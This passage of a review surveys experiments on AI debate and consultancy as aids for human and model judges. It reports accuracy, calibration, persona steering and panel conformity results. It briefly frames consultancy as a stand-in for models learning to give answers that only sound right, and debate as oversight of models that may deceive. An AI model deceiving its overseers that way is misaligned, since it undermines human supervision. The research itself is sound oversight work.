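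The two groups also started with similar accuracy, so the claims may not have challenged their worldviews much. Some are about questions where a sceptic has no obvious reason to take a side, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They corrected a wrong answer in roughly 15.5% of sessions of each kind, so debate's advantage in this group came from judges abandoning fewer right answers. In 46 of the 52 consultancies where a mainstream judge abandoned a right answer, the consultant was arguing for the wrong one. Among sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

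Debate also improved the judges' calibration, which is how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)² / n

Here cᵢ is the judge's confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%.

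The scores should be read with some caution because of the 0-to-100 confidence scale. Someone choosing between "true" and "false" should be at least 50% sure of the choice, but some judges reported less than 40%. They were probably reporting how strongly they felt rather than a probability.

A more serious problem is that Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two conditions at random. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies first, and the researchers then selected 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised as a group. Their initial accuracy was less than two points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This selection does not explain the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, which compares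 the same people before and after a debate. However, no comparison group reconsidered the claims without help.

### Judges with little knowledge of the subject

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), uses a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and subjects that few people know well. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into such flights but decided they were not viable. No experts in these fields checked the statements.

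Participants chose a statement, read a debate of at most 600 words and chose again. The debaters had the knowledge from their training but no hidden document, and participants were told not to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate experiment (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The comparison is hard to interpret because the debate group started almost ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, and so had more mistakes to correct.

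Part of the improvement could come from people who guessed and then guessed again. In the debate group, 23 people changed their answer. If those who started out right had been as likely to change as those who started out wrong, the number of right answers would have grown by about 4. It grew by 15, so guessing again cannot explain most of the improvement.

In two other experiments in the same study, participants read a debate and answered alone, as the main group did, before discussing the question with other people or with AI models. The table treats these two groups as repetitions of the main experiment.

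| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |
| All who read a debate | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 17.9% | 7.7% |

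Accuracy rose by 16 points in the main group, the largest gain of the three groups. Over all 324 people, it rose by about 10 points, from a starting level close to that of the consultancy group. The 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect.

Carro and colleagues tested each condition against its own starting point but report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. At the end, 53 of 92 answers were right in the main debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. A standard test of two proportions finds no significant difference (p is about 0.25), and including all 324 debate readers lowers p to about 0.11. Comparing the two groups' changes in accuracy instead gives a p-value of about 0.03, but this comparison favours the group with more room to improve and does not correct for the study's many other tests. The experiment therefore gives good evidence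 that reading a debate helps, but only weak evidence that people end up more accurate than after a consultancy.

The evidence on harmful changes is much clearer. In the main debate group, 4 of the 92 people went from right to wrong, compared with 18 of the 80 in the consultancy group, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The two groups corrected mistakes about equally often. The mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study showed the same pattern.

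The groups may have differed in other ways. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, and the better-paid participants may have read more carefully. Consultancy participants also had to question the adviser, whereas debate participants only had to read a finished transcript.

People's general beliefs about the technology also affected the results. Some people began with a false belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main debate group, the debate raised these people's accuracy from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. Accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%.

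Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. A debate would be more useful for annotation if it also helped with later items. Before the debate, 50.6% were right about its subject, and afterwards 58.4% were right about the new question. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with no benefit. Carro and colleagues take the similar final accuracy in the two debate conditions as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the interval for the difference between the conditions runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

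Average confidence rose after both consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) and debate (from 58 to 68), although accuracy fell slightly after consultancy. Confidence was still a useful guide to accuracy among people who had read a debate, as those who reported at least 75 were right 74% of the time. In the hidden-text experiment of Khan and colleagues, judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 94% of the time and made 65% of the judgements. An annotation project could send less confident answers to another person, but it should first check on its own items that confident annotators are more accurate.

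### Voting and discussion among people who have read a debate

To test voting, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were significant.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produces the largest gains, but some of the gain comes from the low starting point. A better comparison is with individuals who had read a debate. They were right 58.6% of the time across the three experiments. If three such people judged independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is about how well the plain vote did. The vote was also no more accurate than the individuals in the human discussion experiment, 63.0% of whom were right before they began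 to talk.

Weighting votes by confidence produced two more right answers out of 72 than the plain vote, both before and after the debate. This difference is too small to show that weighting helps. Weighting also carries a risk, because if an argument makes people confident in a wrong answer, their votes count for more.

Group discussion did not improve accuracy beyond the benefit of reading the debate. In the human experiment, groups of two to four people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after it. Six people changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71.

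Participants who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain of three people out of 105, which was not significant. One model had instructions to believe the truth about the technology in general, and the other to believe the opposite.

Discussion among annotators may still be useful in other settings. These participants were strangers with no expertise in the subject, and they had all just read the same arguments, so they had little new to tell each other. The mathematics teachers in the study by He and colleagues, by contrast, each brought their own reading of the lesson. But when annotators have all read the same debate, a vote is quicker than a discussion and seems to work at least as well.

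### Consultancy as a weak rival

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a deliberate worst case. Developers often train models on human ratings, and if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, a model may learn to give answers that only sound right. Consultancy represents this danger with an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Like debate, it gives each answer an equal chance, so a judge gains nothing by always trusting the adviser. This makes it a reasonable baseline for studying how people could supervise a system they can't trust. But people choosing a tool for annotators would not consider an adviser who is wrong half of the time.

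The COVID-19 study allows a rough estimate of how good an adviser has to be to match debate. According to the figures of Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of those in which it argued for the wrong one. If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, the judges' expected accuracy is

accuracy = 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

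This estimate reaches the 70% observed after debate when q is about 0.7. By the same estimate, an adviser who is right 80% of the time would bring the judges to about 75%, 5 points more than debate did. The calculation assumes that people would react to an ordinary answer as they did to the consultant, who had instructions to persuade them. They might trust a plain answer more, which would help when the answer is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

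Many current models would pass this threshold on questions like these. When Carro and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose between their pairs of statements without a debate, the models were right between 84% and 93% of the time. People who read a debate were right 59% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying any one model's answers.

Supporters of debate could reply that this misses its purpose, since a plain answer is useless when nobody knows whether to trust the model. This is a strong argument for questions on which the model may be trying to deceive people. It also has some force in ordinary annotation, because a person who checks a model's labels can improve only the wrong ones. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators accepted most of the GPT-4 labels they were shown. In a debate, one side always argues against the model's preferred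 label. The important figures for annotation are therefore how often debate readers choose correctly when the model is wrong, and how often the debate leads them to reject a correct label. None of the human studies reports results separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

### What a comparison with balanced evidence would show

A debate gives its readers evidence for both answers, an argument for each and replies to those arguments. Consultancy presents only one side, so comparing it with debate can't show which of these elements is useful. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* comes closer to separating them. One group saw the passages selected for both answers without the arguments, and it was the most accurate.

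*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found something similar when people used a model to help check factual claims. Explanations for both sides led to more accurate decisions than a single explanation when the single explanation was wrong, but to somewhat less accurate ones when it was right. Explanations for both sides were not significantly better than the retrieved passages, and adding explanations to the passages did not help significantly either. In 41.8% of cases, participants said they had judged mainly by which side's explanation was more convincing, which is a poor method if the model can write a convincing explanation for anything.

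Neither experiment tested a full debate, so debaters' replies to each other could still help. A fairer baseline than consultancy would give the judge a separate argument for each answer, without replies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy and found that debate still did better, though its judges were models rather than people.

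For annotation, a useful experiment would randomly assign people to five conditions: no help, the model's own answer with a short explanation, selected passages supporting each label, separate arguments for each label, and a full debate. If annotators did as well with the passages as with the debate, the benefit would come from finding the evidence, and a project could highlight the relevant sentences instead of generating arguments. If they did as well with separate arguments as with the debate, the debaters' replies to each other would be unnecessary. If they did best overall with the model's own answer, but best with the debate on items the model got wrong, the project could use debates only where it has reason to doubt the model. DREAM's trial with crowdworkers compared only no help and a full debate.

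The experiment should also measure time. Sessions in the COVID-19 study averaged about 11 minutes. At the $16 an hour that Rahman and colleagues paid for their initial survey, each judgement would cost almost $3, about 35 times what Hakimi and colleagues paid for each human label on a TikTok comment. Reading a finished transcript would be quicker, but the same money might buy several more annotators who work without a debate.

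Questions of taste need a different test. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges were trying to work out which answer the question's author had marked as right, so when a question was ambiguous, the debaters could argue about what the author must have meant. Annotation guidelines sometimes provide a similar standard, and a debate might then help an annotator apply a difficult rule. No such standard settles the necklace question, so persuading the third rater to agree with the other two would not have improved her judgement. For questions like this, researchers could compare how much labels vary among people who have read a debate and people who have not, and see whether the change depends on which side had the better-written arguments.

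## Whether model judges respond to a debate as people do

A model that replaces the human judge of an adversarial debate is simulating human evaluation rather than supporting it, so it has to react to the arguments as a person would. The evidence so far suggests that models often do not. Model judges with personas were more accurate than the people they represented, but the personas did not make their verdicts match those people's more often. After a debate, people with false beliefs improved, while some models with a false belief became more mistaken. On questions without a right answer, how often the verdict was a tie depended almost entirely on which model was judging.

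### Why researchers use model judges, and how they give them beliefs

Relying on human judges limits the size of an experiment. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models, which let them vary the judge, the panel and the rules of discussion. Developers who want to train models through debate also need more verdicts than people could supply. These developers need model judges to be accurate, but researchers who want to predict how people would react to a debate need model judges that respond as people do.

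A model often has too much prior knowledge to stand in for a person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement in 85% of the technology questions before it read any debate, while people were right about half the time. Researchers therefore give the judge a belief, most simply by stating it in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any question. Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a belief about a technology and asked it to respond "authentically from this perspective". For the final verdict, they told it to ignore its general knowledge, take its belief into account, and revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as contradictory, so its verdict may reflect how it balances instructions rather than how it weighs arguments.

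A persona can describe a person as well as state the belief. Rahman and colleagues based their personas on the participants in their human experiment. Each prompt gave a participant's age, gender, education, income, religion and politics, and their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues randomly combined five attributes, such as religion and political affiliation, so their personas did not represent particular people.

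Researchers can also change the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Carro and colleagues did this with a method called persona capping.

1. The model answers 50 science questions under each of three descriptions of a persona. It also answers questions as its ordinary self.
2. At each layer, a program subtracts the average activation for the ordinary answers from the average for the persona's answers. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, v, that represents the persona.
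3. While the model judges a debate, the program adjusts the activation h at eight neighbouring layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation already points in the persona's direction, and τ is a minimum based on the persona's own answers, although the method's name suggests a cap. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2 and τ is 5, the program adds three units of v. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 6, the program changes nothing.

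Carro and colleagues relied on stereotypes to choose their personas. For example, they expected a physicist and an astronomer to hold true beliefs about technology, and a pessimistic artist and someone afraid of flying to hold false ones.

In three small open models, the first answer fitted the intended belief 58% of the time with capping alone, 76% with the system prompt alone, and 79% with all three methods together, which was not significantly better than the prompt alone. In commercial models, the figure with the system prompt was 87%. People's answers fitted their own general beliefs only 67% of the time, so the models followed their beliefs more rigidly than people did, even before the debate began.

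### Personas and the people they represented

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judges assess the same COVID-19 claims as their human participants. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, judges without personas 69.8%, and judges with personas 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the personas. Judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and could adapt their arguments to it, but 77.3% is the fairer comparison because the debaters had no such information about the human judges.

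Rahman and colleagues see this accuracy as a reason to use persona judges to supervise AI systems, but it is a failure if the aim is to reproduce human judgements. After the debate, people got about 30% of the claims wrong and the persona judges got 23% wrong, so their verdicts must have differed on at least about 7% of claims. Matching human accuracy would not be enough either, because the judges could still make their mistakes on different claims than people do.

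The study also compares individual verdicts by running a model judge, under the same protocol, on each claim that a person had judged. After a debate, model judges without personas agreed with the human verdict 67.9% of the time and those with personas 66.1%, a difference of about eight verdicts over 448 sessions. Personas slightly raised agreement with mainstream participants, from 65.5% to 67.2%, but lowered agreement with sceptics, from 70.4% to 64.8%.

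Rahman and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from guessing, which is a low standard for two judges who are both usually right. If a person is right 70.1% of the time and a persona judge is independently right 77.3% of the time, they will agree on

0.701 × 0.773 + 0.299 × 0.227 = 0.61

or 61% of the claims. The actual match was about 5 points higher. For judges without personas, the same calculation gives 58%, and the actual match was 10 points higher. Some of this extra agreement probably comes from claims that are hard for everyone. The personas seem to have made GPT-4o more accurate without making it more like the people they described.

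Personas did raise the match in consultancies, from 52.2% to 64.7%. It is unclear whether each persona captured something about its own participant or any persona would have had the same effect. The researchers could test this by swapping personas between participants and seeing whether the match falls.

### Debate when the judge has a true or false belief

Carro and colleagues tested how a judge's starting belief affects its response to a debate. Their human participants and model judges read the same kind of debate, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People brought their own beliefs, while the models received theirs in the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the debate.

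| Judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate group | 61.7 | 70.2 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 | 99.5 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 94.9 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 20.2 |

For Claude, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge already had. Only four answers out of 198 changed in one group and ten in the other, and neither change is statistically significant. The pattern is probably real, though, because it appeared in all seven of the study's experiments with panels of judges, before the judges had spoken to each other. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, with significant changes in both groups.

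The debate format may encourage this. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so a judge always heard one side defend the belief in its prompt. A judge that follows its prompt closely could choose that side. In a consultancy, the only adviser contradicts the judge's belief half of the time. Claude abandoned its assigned belief more often in this format, and its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false but fell from 92% to 75% when it was true.

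People with false beliefs responded differently. Those in the debate group became more accurate, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 37.5% to 34.4%, a loss of one person out of 32. These groups are small, so the figures are rough. Still, a researcher using Claude to predict which method would help misinformed people would have chosen consultancy, but the human results favour debate.

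GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closer to people, since debate improved their answers whichever belief they started with. Gemini improved the most of any model when it started with a false belief, but its accuracy still reached only 20%, compared with 44% for people. Debate can therefore appear to help or harm misinformed judges depending on which model plays them.

People also became more confident after a debate, while every commercial model with an assigned belief became less confident. Among the small open models, Qwen2.5-7B became more confident when its prompt gave it a false belief, even as its accuracy fell. In the panel experiments, judges with a false belief were usually less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When one of their right answers was randomly paired with one of their wrong answers, the right one had the higher confidence only 10% to 37% of the time.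 Selecting only these judges' confident verdicts would therefore keep more of the wrong ones, although a similar rule worked for people.

When the judges were not assigned a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (11 more correct answers out of 198), which is barely statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which is not quite significant, and the other three commercial models' accuracy changed little. All five models started well above human accuracy, so the debate could give them little new information.

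Smaller models did worse. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read the debates. The order of the arguments explains much of the decline. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was right in 83.3% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and in 42.4% when it came second. The order had no significant effect on Claude.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had also found mixed results when comparing debate with letting the judge answer the question directly. According to the summary in Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debate was better when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, but not consistently better on other tasks. Extra rounds brought no significant benefit. Carro and colleagues add that, without a hidden article, debate could lower accuracy when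 the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

One possible explanation is that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, since a judge that is too weak can't evaluate their arguments and one that is too similar has little to learn from them. Carro and colleagues cautiously suggest that Gemma was too weak and Claude Sonnet 4 too similar to the debaters. But the gap between people and the debaters was presumably even larger, and people still benefited. Another explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that training models to answer questions directly may leave them poorly prepared to judge a debate.

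### Conformity in panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three or seven model judges. They gave the true belief to just over half the judges in some panels and just under half in the others. The judges read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed the debate over three rounds. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the mixed panels, the judges came from five models and had demographic personas.

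The discussions led judges to conform. In panels of three Claude judges, those whose verdict after the debate was in the minority changed it 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the instructions required a consensus, the rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority.

Forced consensus also lowered the panels' accuracy, from 49.0% for the majority verdicts after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion. Nearly all of the loss occurred in panels where most judges had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it could not agree, which may explain much of the loss. About 16 of the 386 panels could not agree, and the number of right verdicts fell by 19. An annotation project need not treat a failure to agree as an error, because it could escalate the item. Panels that voted without discussion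 were right 53.8% of the time.

If judges changed their minds only in response to better arguments, minority judges who began with the right answer would abandon it less often than those who began with a wrong answer would correct it. The table shows how often each happened in panels that did not have to agree.

| Panel | Minority judges with a true belief who abandoned the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted the right answer |
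|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When the judges were all copies of Claude, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among similar judges, which would count against the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But the difference was not significant in their direct test on panels of three. There is stronger evidence that mixing the judges reverses the pattern, though only for panels of seven.

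Discussion also improved individual judges' accuracy in mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in panels of seven Claude judges fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges were right 61.3% of the time before they read the debate, so they gained only 3 points over the whole procedure. The gain could come from the different models or from the personas, since the experiment changed both at once. Carro and colleagues also did not have mixed panels vote without discussion, so the result does not show that mixed judges need to talk to each other.

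Carro and colleagues also recorded the models' answers in the experiment where each person talked to two models, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a true belief | 83.7 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
| People with a true belief | 64.9 | 66.7 | 70.2 |
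| Models with a false belief | 22.1 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| People with a false belief | 33.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |

The models improved after the debate but lost most of that gain in the discussion, while people improved slightly at both stages. None of the human changes was significant, so the difference in timing is uncertain. But the gap between judges with true beliefs and those with false beliefs was at least 62 points among the models at every stage, and at most 32 points among people. Simulating annotators from two opposing groups in this way would probably exaggerate how much the groups disagree.

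### Questions without a right answer

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models remain neutral on questions where people legitimately differ. The researchers collected about 900 questions with two defensible answers, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The questions covered taste, moral dilemmas, social customs, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. When many people had already answered a question, the researchers generally kept it only if no answer had more than 70% support.

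They tested five models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four roles.

- As an answerer, the model could take either side or call the question debatable.
- As a pairwise judge, it compared two short answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie.
- As a pointwise judge, it scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie.
- In a debate, two copies argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

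The models were generally most neutral when answering directly. On matters of taste, GPT-4o was neutral 34 percentage points less often when judging a debate than when answering directly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral 58 points less often. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate does not preserve neutrality.

Pairwise judging is often the more relevant comparison for annotation, because many projects ask which of two answers is better. Pairwise judges were usually even less neutral than debate, which produced more ties in 33 of the 35 combinations of five models and seven kinds of question. GPT-4o's neutrality on matters of taste fell by 75 points when it acted as a pairwise judge. A longer exchange may make it easier for a judge to see that both sides have reasonable arguments.

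The share of ties depended mainly on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie in 62% to 65% of debates and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8% to 11%, whichever model supplied the debaters. Radharapu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that judges stick to their initial stance regardless of the arguments. The tie rates alone don't show this, because with different debaters a judge could pick many different winners, or declare ties on different questions, and still have the same share of ties. But if a project treats ties as a sign that people would disagree, the choice of judge largely determines how many items it will flag.

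A judge can stay neutral without reflecting what people think. Radharapu and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, so a judge that always declares a tie produces an even split. For a question that divides people 70 to 30, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers is 0.03 for this judge and 0.17 for one that always picks the majority's side. Always declaring a tie therefore scores well on questions chosen because people disagree about them, but it would score badly on a question where almost everyone gives the same answer. For the necklace pair, it would give three ties, although all three raters had a preference.

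Radharapu and colleagues compared verdicts from pairwise and pointwise judges, but not from debates, with the spread of human answers. The more decisive judges matched people less well. The judges' preferences also tended to follow a pattern. For example, they often favoured saving the larger number of people in moral dilemmas, and they preferred watching sport on television because it is convenient. Repeating the judgement with the same model would therefore be a poor way to obtain the variety of opinions among people.

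### Opinions before and after a panel debate

Newer models also tend to keep their first opinion, even when there is a lot of disagreement in the debate. Qian had panels of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each panel consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three models from the GPT-5.6 family, or models from different companies. Each model first chose a survey answer on its own, and then the models took turns replying to one another. With each reply, the model reported how strongly it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey answer it now preferred.

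Qian gave the models a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction for each turn. The friendly instruction asked them to look for common ground, and the hostile one asked them to test every position and avoid agreeing without a good reason. Depending on the panel, models reported strong agreement with 71% to 96% of the messages they replied to under friendly instructions, but with only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Their survey answers hardly changed during the debate, with models keeping the same option from their initial answer to their last turn in 92% to 97% of cases.

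In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely rejected the statement about university education. Instructed to be hostile, Terra criticized two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both criticisms and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. A project that escalates items when models sound critical of each other would have sent this one to a human annotator unnecessarily. Comparing the chosen labels, as DREAM does, avoids this problem.

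Many of the debates may have involved little disagreement. Even with neutral instructions, models strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received. Qian therefore ran another test in which one model had secret instructions to oppose the other's main conclusion. The model facing this opposition changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the same debate continued normally. But one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, endorsed its previous statement less strongly after the forced opposition, with its rating falling from 6.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

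The models did change their answers when they fully accepted an objection. When a reply partly disagreed with a model and the model reported strong agreement with that reply, it switched options every time in two kinds of panel and 55% of the time in the third. Each figure comes from only 16 to 20 turns. In one such case, the other model had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first had not considered. Qian suggests giving the members of a panel different information or tools, because models with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely have anything decisive to tell each other, but the study does not test this.

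Stating an answer seems to have affected the models more than debating it. Qian measured the probability that two of the models assigned to each survey option. Qwen gave the option it went on to choose an average probability of 46% before it had given any answer, and 93% once its own answer was part of the conversation. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. A researcher who wants to preserve a model's uncertainty should therefore record the probabilities before asking it to answer.

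Even those early probabilities may not resemble the spread of opinion among people. Qian did not compare the models' answers with the survey respondents', so the study cannot show whether the answers were realistic before or after the debate. A model that keeps its opinion may still be simulating people accurately, since people often keep theirs after an argument too. To test how closely the models match people, researchers would have to ask a group of people the same questions before and after they read the same debate, then compare the spread of their answers and the share who changed their minds with the models' results.
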